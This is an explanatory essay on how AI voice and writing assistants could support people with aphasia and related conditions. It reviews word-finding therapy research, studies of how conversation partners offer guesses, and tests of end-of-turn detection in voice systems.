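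Waiting keeps a model's stock phrases out of a user's messages, but listeners who know that AI is common in these devices still can't tell which messages it wrote, so waiting can't remove their suspicion. Zisk and Niemeijer expect language models to help mainly people who are fully literate and have significant motor disabilities, for whom checking a sentence is easier than typing one. That group would include the two men with ALS who tested SpeakFaster. The prospects are much less encouraging for people with aphasia, who may have trouble checking the output. Zisk and Niemeijer also say that expert users have the right to decide for themselves whether the trade-off is worth it.

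The authorship argument is about what people are owed, so experiments can't settle it. Its weakness is that someone can keep full control of their words and end up saying nothing, as happened to the AAC users who missed their chance to make a joke. The argument is therefore weaker for small talk than for a message to a doctor or a bank.

### Does searching for a word make it easier to find next time?

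The practice argument comes from research on treating anomia. A therapist might show someone a picture of a harp, let them try to name it, and then tell them the answer. Psychologists call the attempt to recall a word *retrieval practice*. The main alternative is *errorless learning*, in which the therapist shows the picture, says "harp" straight away and has the person repeat it, so that they don't rehearse a mistake such as "guitar".

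Erica Middleton and colleagues at the Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute found that people with aphasia improved more when they tried to name an object and then received feedback than when they heard the name and repeated it. They also improved more when more time or more items separated attempts at the same word. These results fit a larger body of research on learning. In *Retrieval Practice and Errorless Learning in Naming*, Tian, Mailend and colleagues (2025) call the benefit of retrieval practice "ubiquitous", though they found that its size in people with aphasia depended on the person's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

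This seems to be a strong argument against completion. An assistant that fills in "lift" before the man has tried to say it takes away a chance for him to retrieve the word. It may even give him less practice than errorless learning, in which he would at least repeat the word aloud.

However, the result is hard to apply to conversation. In the experiments, the person received feedback after each attempt. A therapist with a picture of a harp knows the answer is "harp", but an assistant doesn't know what the father is trying to say, and would give him the wrong feedback by telling him the word is "time". Therapists can also bring the same word back at planned intervals, whereas in daily life a person might need "physiotherapist" four times in one morning and then not again for a month.

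Middleton and colleagues found that successful retrievals helped more than failed ones, which limits how long it makes sense to wait. If the man finds "lift" after eight seconds, he has had useful practice. If he struggles for a minute and gives up, he has probably gained less and may be too tired for the next sentence. The research therefore supports letting him try first more than leaving him without help. An assistant that waits, then supplies the right word once he is clearly stuck, would follow roughly the same order as retrieval practice with feedback.

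The argument also depends on why the person needs help. Errorless learning, which prevents wrong guesses by giving people the answer, may be the better method for people with serious memory problems. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, describes a typical experiment in which people see the letters "BR" and either guess the word or are told immediately that it is "BREAD". Someone who guesses "BRING" has to remember later that it was wrong. A person with severe memory impairment may not remember the correction and may keep making the error. This suggests that leaving a person with dementia to guess a grandchild's name could do more harm than telling them, at least if the aim is for them to learn it.

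Children differ from adults with aphasia because they are learning language for the first time rather than recovering it. Griffiths and colleagues describe a speech therapist helping a child tell the story behind a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt, who the story is about and who else was there, and the child answers one word at a time on a communication device. A language model could turn the photograph into a neat paragraph immediately, but the child would miss a chance to learn to tell a story. Zisk and Niemeijer make a similar comparison with calculators, noting that people need some mathematics to use one well but don't learn it by using one.

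For adults, practice seems the weakest of the three arguments. The experiments measured how well people named objects in training, so they don't show that an assistant's pauses would improve anyone's conversation. Even if they did, the father wants to tell his daughter about Sunday, and he may prefer to do his word-finding exercises at another time. An assistant that withholds help for his own good would disregard that preference, whereas a practice mode that he can switch on would let him choose when to practice.

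### Help that works and still annoys

A listener may withhold help out of respect, but people with aphasia often want help and ask for it. They also reject it, and *The paradox of helping* (Gillespie and Hald, 2017) describes the same people doing both, sometimes within the same minute.

Gillespie and Hald filmed 20 people with aphasia, each planning a meal for a guest with a partner, parent or adult child. Seven of the 20 had severe aphasia, a group that Leaman and Archer left out. Across the conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, the relatives tried to help 1,310 times. About two-thirds of the attempts that the researchers could assess were effective, and some kinds of help worked much better than others.

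| Help from the relative | Times used | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for the person | 40 | 85% |
| Checking agreement | 79 | 84% |
| Offering options | 147 | 70% |
| Prompting with questions | 165 | 64% |
| Rephrasing | 164 | 57% |

Speaking for the person was the most effective kind of help, which counts against the view that listeners should always wait. But Gillespie and Hald counted help as effective if the other person accepted it or if it produced a response that the helper accepted. A wrong guess would therefore count as effective if the person nodded because he was tired of the subject. The relatives also lived with the people they were helping, and knew far more about their friends, habits and favourite meals than a general-purpose assistant would.

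The relatives also controlled much of the conversation as they helped. They spoke an average of 412 words to the other person's 156, which isn't surprising given the aphasia. A better measure of control is how often each person steered the conversation rather than just responding. On a scale of one to six, the relatives scored 3.58 and the people with aphasia 2.08. This gap of 1.5 is much closer to the 1.97 found in a court trial than to the 0.07 found between friends chatting. In one conversation, a man with aphasia read the question about whom to invite and quickly answered "Alex". His partner ignored this and asked him whom he would invite, "first name only".

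People with aphasia asked for help 44 times and openly refused it 36 times. They also interrupted 133 times, which Gillespie and Hald treat as a milder sign of resistance. One woman told her husband "don't correct me" when he pointed out a spelling mistake, and shushed him twice as he kept explaining and reading. Soon afterwards she got stuck on a word and pointed to it so he would read it to her.

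In Gillespie and Hald's explanation, help gets the task done but also shows everyone present that the person couldn't do it alone. Failed help makes this worse, because the person has had to accept assistance and still looks unable to cope. Jeanne, a stroke survivor whom Martinelli interviewed, described something similar in her rehabilitation. Staff brought lunch to her table while other patients queued to choose their own, and they did her laundry and decided where her clothes went. She said this "made us feel lower."

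We can't tell from the results how often this happens at home. The task was artificial, and a speech therapist was in the room, which may have encouraged some relatives to behave like teachers. Two coders also agreed only moderately on what counted as help or resistance. Even so, the woman with the spelling mistake shows the problem with setting an assistant to always wait or always help. Help would have annoyed her at first, but a minute later she pointed to the word and needed it.

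Gillespie and Hald suggest giving people simple gestures for "stop talking", "slow down", "rephrase" and "repeat". An assistant could offer a large "wait" button and an equally large "help" button, so the user could choose differently from one sentence to the next. The buttons would not help someone who can't recognise or press the right one when they're stuck, so the assistant would still need a sensible default.

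### When waiting becomes a test

Withholding help can also expose the impairment, and more harshly than helping does. Yang, Ma and Wilkinson (2025), in *Making people with aphasia speak for themselves in conversation*, recorded Mandarin-speaking families at home and found two wives who regularly asked their husbands *test questions*, which are questions the asker can already answer. The researchers analysed 44 of these episodes. When the men failed to answer, the wives repeated the question, demanded an answer or told them off. The wives gave a real clue, such as a hint about the word's meaning, in only one episode.

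One of the men, Fang, could hold a conversation but had trouble finding words. When his wife asked which floor they lived on, he said three and later five, but the answer was two. She angrily repeated his mistakes, told him to go and sleep outside the window, and eventually gave the answer herself. The other man, Mao, had much more severe aphasia and could say little beyond one stock phrase. His wife kept pressing him to say "dates" until he swore and threw the dates across the room.

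Yang and colleagues contrast this with two gentler responses. One woman whose husband couldn't name the book he was listening to soon supplied an answer herself and moved on. Another helped her husband remember their granddaughter's name by giving him a clue and then the first sounds, until he could say the whole name. Giving clues is a middle course between supplying the answer and refusing all help. Supplying the answer keeps the conversation moving but gives the person no further chance to find it, while refusing all help treats them as an independent speaker but leaves them to fail at length in public.

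This evidence comes from two couples among the six families the researchers recorded, and both wives were openly critical. Yang and colleagues also suggest that Chinese ideas about teaching and authority may have played a part. The patient partners in Leaman and Archer's study show that waiting doesn't have to go this way. They didn't know what the person was going to say, and they wanted to find out. A wife who asks her husband the colour of her clothes already knows the answer, so his reply only shows whether he can give it.

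Yang and colleagues use the term "exam halt" for a pattern other researchers have described, in which a person with aphasia asks for a word and their partner, who knows it, tells them to keep trying. An assistant's waiting is less like a test because the assistant usually doesn't know the answer. But it would be doing much the same as the partner if it had a confident guess, the user pressed "help", and it withheld the guess to encourage practice. Repeating "Please finish your sentence" would be no better, since it makes the same demand again without making it any easier to meet.

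Letting an unfinished thought drop also has drawbacks. Martinelli also studied healthcare students talking with people with aphasia. When the students neither said what they thought the person meant nor helped complete an unfinished turn, they missed chances to check their understanding and may have lost information. If a patient stops after "the pain is...", the listener eventually needs to respond.

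How long an assistant can reasonably wait depends partly on who else is waiting. The father is dictating a text message, so his daughter won't notice the silence. He could take a minute over "lift", or put the phone down and come back to it later, and lose only his own time and effort. Taking a minute over a word at a café counter, with a queue behind him, could be humiliating.

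## The case for offering a guess as a question

Many researchers who study conversation describe something between waiting, which leaves all the work to the speaker, and silent completion, which takes the decision away from them. People do it all the time without noticing. One person starts a sentence, another supplies a missing word, and the first accepts or rejects it. On this view, people build meaning together, and a good partner can supply words freely as long as the speaker has the final say.

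In the Sunday lunch example, an assistant working this way might ask "You don't have a lift?" Asking lets the father reject a wrong guess, but it doesn't make the guess any better, because the assistant would need the same guess to complete his sentence silently.

### How one couple searched for words

The closest look at this kind of help is a study of one married couple. In *Partnership in Conversation*, Oelschlaeger and Damico (2000) studied Ed, a draftsman who had moderately severe aphasia after a stroke six years earlier, and his wife, M. The couple filmed eight conversations at home, 266 minutes in all, some of them with a researcher or a graduate student at the table. On 38 occasions, or about once every seven minutes, Ed got stuck on a word and M joined the search, using four strategies in all.

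| Strategy | What M did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Offered a word as a question | "Times?" |
| Alternative guess | Offered another word after Ed said no | "MRI?", then "Angioplasty?" |
| Completion | Stated the word as a fact | "Okra." |
| Closing | Showed that she understood well enough to move on | "The president or whatever it's called" |

In the "Times?" exchange, Ed was telling the student how often his speech therapist used to film him. He said "I'd say ten" and stopped. He paused three times, for about two seconds each, with an "uh" or two in between. M watched him and nodded but didn't speak. She asked "Times?" only after Ed looked down and said he couldn't think of the name of it. Ed looked back at the student and repeated, "Times."

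M clearly knew the word. Oelschlaeger and Damico say she offered it as a question because a question calls for a reply, which gives Ed the next turn. He gets to say whether the word is right, and by repeating it he finishes his own sentence in front of the student. If M had stated the word, the sentence would have been complete without him, and she could have carried on telling his story.

Asking matters more when the guess is wrong. In another conversation, Ed was describing what the hospital did after his stroke and asked, "What do you call it?" M tried "MRI?" and "Angioplasty?", and the student tried "EEG?" Ed said no to all three, which didn't help them much because each no ruled out only one procedure. Then he tried the word again himself and said "srays". M asked, "An x-ray?", and Ed repeated it and went on with the story.

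All the failed guesses were sensible, and a language model that had read the conversation might well have made them too. If it had completed the sentence silently, Ed's medical history would have wrongly included a scan or a heart procedure. Because the others kept asking, Ed had another turn to give the clue that showed what he meant.

### When M didn't ask

M sometimes just said the word. While listing what they had planted in the garden, Ed looked at her and drew out the end of "There's a..." She said, "Okra," and he replied, "Okra, that's it." She had helped plant the garden, so there was little doubt about the answer.

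In *Joint productions as a conversational strategy in aphasia* (1998), an earlier paper on the same recordings, Oelschlaeger and Damico counted how often M did each. They found 40 joint word searches, two more than in the later paper, and M phrased her contribution as a question in 75% of them. She also finished 31 of Ed's sentences when he wasn't obviously looking for a word, and 84% of those endings were statements. For example, when Ed said they already had some audiobook tapes and got as far as "but", M added that they just didn't have the player.

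The later paper warns that flatly completing Ed's sentence takes over his turn and can make him look incapable of finishing it. The earlier paper treats finishing his sentences as a sign of closeness that also saves him effort. Both views seem plausible, and which one applies may depend on who is listening. Between husband and wife, a finished sentence can show that they are thinking alike, but a visitor may conclude that M has to talk for him.

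Even M got some endings wrong. When Ed was talking about a co-worker's family and had mentioned the mother and said "sick", M finished with "the stress of home life". He said no and, after a pause, "dad, dad". He rejected three of the 31 endings she supplied. That is a good record, but M had been married to Ed for about thirty years, and he was sitting beside her and could object at once.

M's closing strategy was riskier. Ed wanted to identify a senior person at his company, and she suggested two names, both wrong. She then said "the president or whatever it's called" to move the conversation along. Ed tried again, but she talked over him with "He's the local leader there", and he said, "Yeah." Oelschlaeger and Damico take this as agreement to drop the search. It might equally have been resignation, and they consider closing the strategy that most damaged Ed's standing as a speaker.

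### Signs that help is welcome

The wait before "Times?" suggests that getting stuck is not in itself a request for help. Oelschlaeger and Damico found signs of difficulty, such as pauses and looking away, in all 40 joint searches, but Ed also showed such signs many times when M didn't join in. She often seemed to join in because he invited her. He looked directly at her in 22 of the 40 searches, and across the recordings he asked her an outright question 12 times. At other times he drew out the last sound of a word, nodded towards her or moved his hand.

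*Collaborative participation in aphasic word searching* (Laakso, 2015) describes similar signals among Finnish speakers, who look or point at a partner to invite help and look away or hold up a palm when they want to carry on themselves. These signals aren't perfectly consistent. Ed looked down just as he gave up on "times", and his meaning became clear only when he said he couldn't think of the name.

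Care partners seem to like being asked for help finding a word. In a 2026 survey of 95 partners of people with primary progressive aphasia, a form of dementia that affects language first, 32% said it was very helpful when the person asked for this help, and 27% said the same of filling in missing words themselves. *Care Partner Perceptions of Conversation Difficulties, Strategy Use, and Psychosocial Impacts* (Roberts, Bona and Rogalski, 2026) cautions that partners' impressions of what works can differ from what actually works. The survey also didn't include the people with aphasia.

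### A conversation with three words

Ed could say "srays" when the guesses went wrong, but Rob, a New York lawyer, had only three words after a stroke in 1979: "yes", "no" and "and". He still understood what other people said to him. *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man* (Goodwin, 1995) draws on film of him 13 years after the stroke with his wife and a nurse, who worked out what he meant largely by guessing.

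Guessing could be very quick when the other person could see what Rob was dealing with. As the nurse put on his sock, he made a sound and pointed at it. She asked, "Up more?", and he said yes. It was only her second day back after six months away, but she could get most of what she needed to know from looking at the sock.

Breakfast took longer. The nurse asked Rob if he wanted toast. He said "yes" in a tone that suggested there was more to come, then "no", and rocked his hand from side to side. She assumed he wanted toast and began asking what to put on it. He refused cheese and butter, and said "no" again before she had suggested anything else. His wife suggested jelly, and he looked away in frustration. Then she asked about an English muffin, and he turned sharply back to her. He wanted an English muffin with butter.

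Rob had refused butter a minute before choosing it. Goodwin argues that his "no" was an objection to the line of questioning, because they were discussing spreads before they had found the right bread. An assistant that recorded the "no" as a refusal of butter and never offered it again would have ruled out the correct answer. It would also have missed the clue in his first reply that toast was close to what he wanted.

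Rob's family compared these exchanges to the game Twenty Questions, which helps explain why some took so long. Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers. Naming them one at a time takes 8.5 guesses on average, while questions that split the remaining answers in half, such as "Is it something hot?", find the answer in four. But these broader questions depend on the guesser choosing useful categories, and the muffin was hard to find because everyone was searching among the spreads. They also depend on the user understanding the categories, and one misread answer can eliminate the half of the list that contains the correct item.

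Some searches took much longer than the one at breakfast. Once, Rob's son couldn't work out what his father was trying to tell him on the phone, and the nurse rang back that evening to say they had finally got it, after several hours. Another time, the son drove Rob to a shopping mall, where they went from shop to shop looking for an example of what Rob meant. Goodwin names raising a new subject as one of Rob's greatest difficulties, because the people around him have no shared activity to guess from. An AI assistant has the same difficulty guessing what a user means when the user raises a new subject.

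Still, not guessing can be much worse. Soon after the stroke, Rob pointed and protested while doctors inserted a catheter. They attributed his protests to brain damage and carried on. Three days later, they discovered that they had inserted it wrongly and that he had been in pain the whole time. Nobody had asked what he was pointing at, because nobody assumed he had something to say.

### Hints, guesses and confirmation

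Exchanges like these are common enough in aphasia to have a name, *hint-and-guess sequences*. The person with aphasia gives whatever clues they can, and the partner proposes what they might mean. Laakso and Klippi (1999), in *A closer look at the "hint and guess" sequences in aphasic conversation*, found that the sequences have four distinct phases that are much the same in fluent and non-fluent aphasia. Ahlsén, in *The role of nonverbal information in dialogues involving persons with aphasia*, draws on their work and Goodwin's to list what usually happens: someone establishes that there is a problem, the two people start working on it together, they trade hints and guesses, and they spend some time confirming the result.

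The type of aphasia affects what kind of guess is useful. Laakso and Godt compared two men across 110 of these problem-solving sequences in *Recipient participation in conversations involving participants with fluent or non-fluent aphasia*. One spoke fluently but garbled his words, and his conversation partners could usually fix such problems with one word. When he tried to name an African country and got as far as "vedutrea", his grandson asked if he meant Eritrea, and he did.

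The other man spoke mostly in single nouns, and almost everything he said needed interpreting. When his wife asked whether he had taken pictures at a birthday party, he eventually said "twenty", "five" and "pictures". She suggested he meant pictures he hadn't taken. He answered, "No, but that...", and fell silent. She had all the important words but still had to guess how they fitted together, so an assistant that only predicts the next word would be of little use to him.

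### Checking the whole message

*Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia* turns some of these habits into a method that people can learn. Aura Kagan developed it in Toronto on the idea that people with aphasia know more than they can say, and that a skilled partner can help them show what they know. The partner first acknowledges the person's competence, for instance by saying "I know you know what you want to say." The partner then helps to reveal that competence by using gestures, drawings and written keywords to make sure the person understands, and by giving them a way to answer, such as pointing to "yes" or "no".

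In the last step, verification, the partner sums up what they think the person has said and asks whether it is right. This step matters because several correctly guessed words can still add up to the wrong message. Suppose the father accepts "lift" and the assistant drafts "I don't have a lift on Sunday, so I'll stay at home." He never said he was staying at home. Reading the whole message back gives him a chance to catch the mistake, provided he can follow the message and his yes is reliable.

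*Training Volunteers as Conversation Partners Using "Supported Conversation for Adults With Aphasia"* (Kagan, Black and colleagues, 2001) reports a controlled trial of the method. The researchers trained 20 volunteers, while 20 others only spent time with people who had aphasia. They then rated how well both groups of volunteers supported their partners and how well those partners communicated. In the table, F compares the difference between the groups with the spread of scores inside them, so a larger F means a clearer difference. The last column is a rough effect size calculated from F. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings associated with training.

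| Rating | F(1, 36) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer acknowledges competence | 19.1 | < .001 | 35% |
| Volunteer reveals competence | 159.0 | < .001 | 82% |
| Partner's social skills | 5.7 | < .023 | 14% |
| Partner's message exchange | 17.6 | < .001 | 33% |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because the people with aphasia received no training themselves. They communicated better because their conversation partners had changed. The very large result for revealing competence is less surprising, since the scale measured what the course had taught. The trial tested the whole method at once, so it can't show how much the verifying step contributed. A higher rating for exchanging messages also doesn't prove that each message was the one the person had in mind.

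Later work suggests that training partners helps, but that new habits are hard to form. Beeke, Beckley and colleagues (2014), in *Conversation focused aphasia therapy*, cite a systematic review which concluded that training improves how partners communicate and probably helps people with chronic aphasia take part. In their own study of two couples, both partners significantly reduced their unhelpful behaviour, mainly test questions like those Yang and colleagues recorded, but neither significantly increased their use of the helpful strategies they had chosen to practise.

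### Can asking be too slow?

Laakso challenges this careful checking. She compared ten conversations at home with ten at the start of therapy sessions. Families mostly supplied the missing word at once, and the conversation moved on. When a man pointed at his broken mobile phone and couldn't name it, his daughter said "telephone", he agreed, and they discussed the battery.

The therapists tended to ask questions or give hints instead, even when the person was looking straight at them for help. One asked a woman when her summer holiday began. The woman struggled, and the therapist asked which month. She struggled again, hit the table and said she couldn't get the word out. The therapist then gave her the beginning of the Finnish word for Midsummer, and she completed it. Laakso thinks some therapists hold back because Kagan compared a good partner to a ramp, which helps people speak for themselves.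 Laakso argues that therapists who take this to mean they should never supply words make the difficulty more obvious and can bring the conversation to a halt.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the therapists, who knew less about their clients' lives and whose job was partly to get people practising. But it does distinguish two kinds of question that are easy to confuse. The woman has to find the word herself when she is asked "Which month?", but only has to say whether it is right when she is asked "Midsummer?" Laakso's findings don't count against quick guesses of the second kind. They do suggest that an assistant shouldn't put a user through several rounds of questions when it already has a good guess and the user has asked for help.

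The daughter's guess, "telephone", said as a flat statement, also worked because her father could answer straight away. In face-to-face talk, people can say no even to a guess made as a statement. Software that sends a message as soon as it has completed it gives the user no such chance, so it has to ask explicitly before sending.

### What an assistant could copy

M was an unusually good guesser, and Oelschlaeger and Damico chose the couple because they talked so well together. The researchers don't know whether M learned her strategies after the stroke or had always talked to Ed that way. She also had knowledge that a general-purpose assistant would lack. When Ed began to name a place he was going to visit, she could supply "Canyon de Chelly" because she was going too. A model may be as good as the student at listing hospital tests, but it won't have the information about the okra unless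 someone has provided it.

An assistant could copy her timing more easily than her knowledge. It could wait through pauses and offer a guess when the user says something like "what's it called?" or presses a help button. A phone that only receives audio can't detect the user looking up for help, so the button would have to replace that glance. People who can neither ask nor press a button would still need another way to invite help.

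The guesses should probably be small. In 79% of the joint word searches, M contributed only one or two words. If the assistant asks "You don't have a lift?", a "no" from the father is fairly easy to interpret, but a "no" to "You don't have a lift and you'd like her to fetch you?" might be rejecting either half. Offering one guess at a time keeps the answer clear for the same reason, although none of these studies compared single guesses with a short list.

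The assistant should also limit how many guesses it offers. If each guess independently has a 30% chance of being right, three guesses will include the right answer about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Real guesses often do worse because they can all rest on the same mistake, as Rob's breakfast shows. After two or three rejected guesses, it makes more sense to question the category than to keep guessing. The assistant could ask "Is it about getting there?" or invite another clue, such as the first sound of the word. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, and the user should be able to stop sooner or keep going.

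When its guesses run out, the assistant could ask the father whether he wants to send "Sunday... I don't..." as it is. It shouldn't settle for a vague phrase the way M did. His daughter knows that he no longer drives, or that his neighbour is away that weekend, so she may write back, "Do you need a lift?"

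## Can an assistant tell a pause from the end of a turn?

Before an assistant can ask "You don't have a lift?", it has to recognise that the father has stopped without finishing. Voice systems use end-of-turn detection to decide whether a speaker has finished. M could watch Ed's face before she offered him a word, but most voice software has only sound to go on, and much of it relies on little more than the length of the silence.

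### Silence timers

In the simplest method, a program labels each fraction of a second of audio as speech or silence. When speech stops, a timer starts. If the person speaks again before time runs out, the timer resets. Otherwise the system treats everything said so far as a complete turn and replies.

These timers are short. OpenAI's guide for voice app developers, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes a silence timer as the default method, and its sample settings end a turn after half a second of silence. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode seems to have worked the same way, according to *Everything Counts* (2025).

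Suppose the father pauses ten times while talking to an assistant, for 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.2, 3, 5 and 9 seconds. If the assistant waits longer before replying, it cuts him off less often but delays every reply, even when he has clearly finished.

| Timer | Pauses cut off | Total waiting over 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 of 10 | 10 seconds |
| 1 second | 6 of 10 | 20 seconds |
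| 2 seconds | 4 of 10 | 40 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 of 10 | 80 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 of 10 | 200 seconds |

Pauses within a turn tend to be longer than the gaps between speakers, so no timer setting can cleanly separate the two. The gaps usually last only a few hundred milliseconds, and an assistant that replied as quickly as a person would interrupt the user during many pauses.

*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between interrupting and replying late in six Turkish video calls. The median pause within a turn lasted half a second. To interrupt no more than one pause in ten, an assistant relying on a timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds before every reply.

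People with aphasia would probably need much longer. *AphaVoice* (2026), a paper on a synthetic voice that imitates aphasia, cites research showing that silence makes up about 61% of speech in non-fluent aphasia, compared with 21% in healthy speakers. Those shares don't show how long each pause lasts, but Ed paused for about two seconds at a time while he searched for "times". An assistant with a half-second timer would have ended his turn at the first pause, and it could have missed much of what Leaman and Archer's participants said after long hesitations.

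Cutting a user off also splits the request. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome, found that Alexa generally treated each utterance as a separate request. If the father says "I don't", pauses, and then says "have a lift", such a system receives two separate requests and may be unable to interpret either.

### Using the words as well as the silence

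Newer systems also use what the person has said. After a tenth of a second of silence, the system in *TASTE2* (2026) uses a language model to estimate whether the turn has ended, and stays quiet if it probably hasn't. OpenAI offers developers a similar feature called semantic detection, which waits longer after a sentence that trails off in "ummm" than after a definite statement.

This should help with "Sunday... I don't...", which is obviously incomplete. It helps much less when the words before the pause already make a sentence. If the father says "I can't come on Sunday", pauses, and then adds "unless you fetch me", a system that sends only the first part sends his daughter a refusal, this time in his own words.

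Bayrak and colleagues tested how well different clues separated pauses from the ends of turns, using 1,211 silences in Turkish speech. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.477 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Clues | Score |
|---|---|
| Words, using a widely available multilingual detector | 0.530 |
| Words, using a model trained on similar Turkish calls | 0.625 |
| Timing, such as how long the person has been speaking | 0.644–0.652 |
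| Words (trained model) and timing together | 0.673–0.682 |

Using the trained model's analysis of the words alongside a silence timer shortened the necessary delay by only about a tenth of a second. No combination scored above 0.642 on speakers who were not in the training data. The language model in this test was tiny by current standards and the recordings totalled less than two hours, so a larger system might do considerably better. But even a system that understood "I can't come on Sunday" perfectly couldn't tell from those words whether the speaker was about to add "unless".

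Tone of voice might help an assistant tell a pause from the end of a turn. Earlier research that Bayrak and colleagues cite found that intonation, a drawn-out last syllable, loudness and gaze all help to show when a turn is ending, and that a combination of these clues is more reliable than any one of them. Their own test used facial movements but not intonation.

Wording could also mislead a system into waiting after the speaker has finished. People with agrammatism leave out grammatical parts, so "Sunday... no lift" may be everything the father intends to say. A detector trained on fluent sentences might keep waiting for a verb. The same problem would arise with the man who told his wife "twenty", "five" and "pictures".

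The detector also depends on an accurate transcript. Cohn and colleagues found that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, made more errors on commands read by people with dementia than on those read by healthy older adults. Those errors could cause a detector to misclassify a sentence as complete or incomplete.

### Systems that listen while they speak

A third approach drops strict turns. A *full-duplex* model processes incoming and outgoing sound at the same time, so it can keep listening while it talks, and it can also stay silent. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live-1, in July 2026 as part of a rebuilt ChatGPT voice mode, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes. Developers got access in September, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

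Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, tested how voice systems handle real pauses. They took 300 moments from recorded conversations when a speaker paused, the listener stayed silent and the speaker then went on. Each pause lasted at least 0.6 seconds, and the median was about one second. They played these moments to several systems, including the full-duplex models PersonaPlex and Moshi, and recorded what each system did. They tested the wording-based setting on only 173 of the pauses.

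| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime, 0.3-second timer | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, 0.5-second timer | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT Realtime, wording-based, most patient setting | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |

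GPT Realtime spoke during 26% of pauses with the shortest timer but only 6% with the patient, wording-based setting. Grok spoke during 7%, but this is less impressive because its first words typically came almost four seconds after the pause began, when the person had usually started talking again. The full-duplex models stayed silent most often, but they also broke into more pauses than the other systems.

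The last column may look worse than it should. The test played several seconds of silence after each recording, so some late replies may have been reasonable responses to that silence. This seems especially likely for the patient setting, where the first words came a median of six seconds after the pause ended.

The same kind of system scores very well on a second test. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on whether they stayed silent while a user was still speaking or pausing. GPT-Realtime-2.1, a newer OpenAI model, stayed silent 99.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did so 98% of the time.

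The pauses in that test lasted between 0.2 and 1 second, and some of the recordings contained no real pause. A system that never spoke would get a perfect score for waiting, and Gemini might have passed many of these trials just by being slow, since it took more than two seconds to speak in Bastani and Modarressi's test. The four commercial models also started speaking within the expected time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of the cases where they should have replied.

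Dong and colleagues also tested whether models could say "mm-hm" at the right moment without taking over. The commercial models did so in less than 4% of cases. Current systems seem much better at keeping quiet than at showing that they are still listening, as Leaman and Archer's patient partners did. Neither test included GPT-Live-1.

### What people can change

Several products let someone adjust how long the system waits, but that person is usually the developer.

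| Product | Setting | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence timer | Length of silence, normally 0.5 seconds | Developer |
| OpenAI, semantic detection | Eagerness: low, medium or high | Developer |
| Inworld, semantic detection | Eagerness: low, medium or high | Developer |
| Siri | How long it waits for the user to finish | User |

The "eagerness" setting controls how soon the system replies. OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, lists maximum waits of 8 seconds for low eagerness, 4 for medium and 2 for high. Inworld, another company that sells voice technology, uses the same labels. Even eight seconds would be too short if the father needed ten to find the word "lift".

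Users can change Siri's setting themselves, but Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* that it makes the user wait after every turn. They consider it a good temporary solution for people with more advanced cognitive impairment.

Developers can also avoid the trade-off in some situations. OpenAI lets them switch off turn detection, or keep it running without an automatic reply. A dictation app could then transcribe what the father says, ignore his pauses and send the message only when he presses a button. This suits a text to his daughter better than a spoken conversation, where pressing a button after every sentence would be tiring. Some users couldn't press a button at all.

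### Tests with people who pause more

The best evidence that adjusting the wait helps comes from people who stammer. Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 of them and analysed recordings from 91. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) reports that retuning when the system stopped listening reduced premature cut-offs by 79.1%.

In a survey of people who stammer, described in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), about 42% said they didn't use voice-based AI at all. One respondent wanted to change the way assistants "stop listening when you start stuttering". A pause may also be deliberate. *Cripping AI* (2026) quotes Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stammers, calling such pauses "meaningful and purposeful".

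Researchers have done more to measure this problem in people with dementia than to test solutions. For a doctoral thesis, *Incremental multi-party conversational AI for people with dementia*, Addlesee recorded people talking to a voice system and found that those with dementia paused significantly more often and for longer than those without. Cohn and colleagues recommend giving people with dementia more time to finish, but they used scripted commands, so they couldn't determine how much more.

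Neither Bastani and Modarressi nor Dong and colleagues report separate results for people with aphasia, dementia or a stammer, so we can infer little from their scores about how these systems would treat the father.

### Asking for the ending or predicting it

No system will detect every pause correctly, so what an assistant does after replying too soon also matters. Many voice assistants make the user start again. In *You have interrupted me again!*, Addlesee and Eshghi tested two alternatives. The assistant could predict the missing words, or ask for them and add the user's answer to what it had already heard.

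They built a collection of 21,000 interrupted questions by removing a name, or something similar such as a date, from the end of complete ones. "Who was the father of Queen Elizabeth II?" became "Who was the father of". They cut the questions there because people often pause before names. Each question came with a database query that had a blank for the missing item.

T5, a language model from 2020, predicted the endings. One version was trained on general questions and answers, and the other on the interrupted questions. The asking method located the blank and filled it with the missing name, as if the user had supplied it. The system then looked up an answer in Wikidata, a large public database.

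| What the system received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The complete question | 46.40% |
| The interrupted question, then the missing words | 45.63% |
| A prediction from T5 trained on interrupted questions | 15.45% |
| A prediction from T5 trained on general questions | 11.30% |

Asking lowered accuracy by only 0.77 percentage points compared with hearing the whole question, while prediction reduced the number of correct answers by about two-thirds. The system also failed on more than half of the complete questions, so the scores are most useful for comparing the rows with each other.

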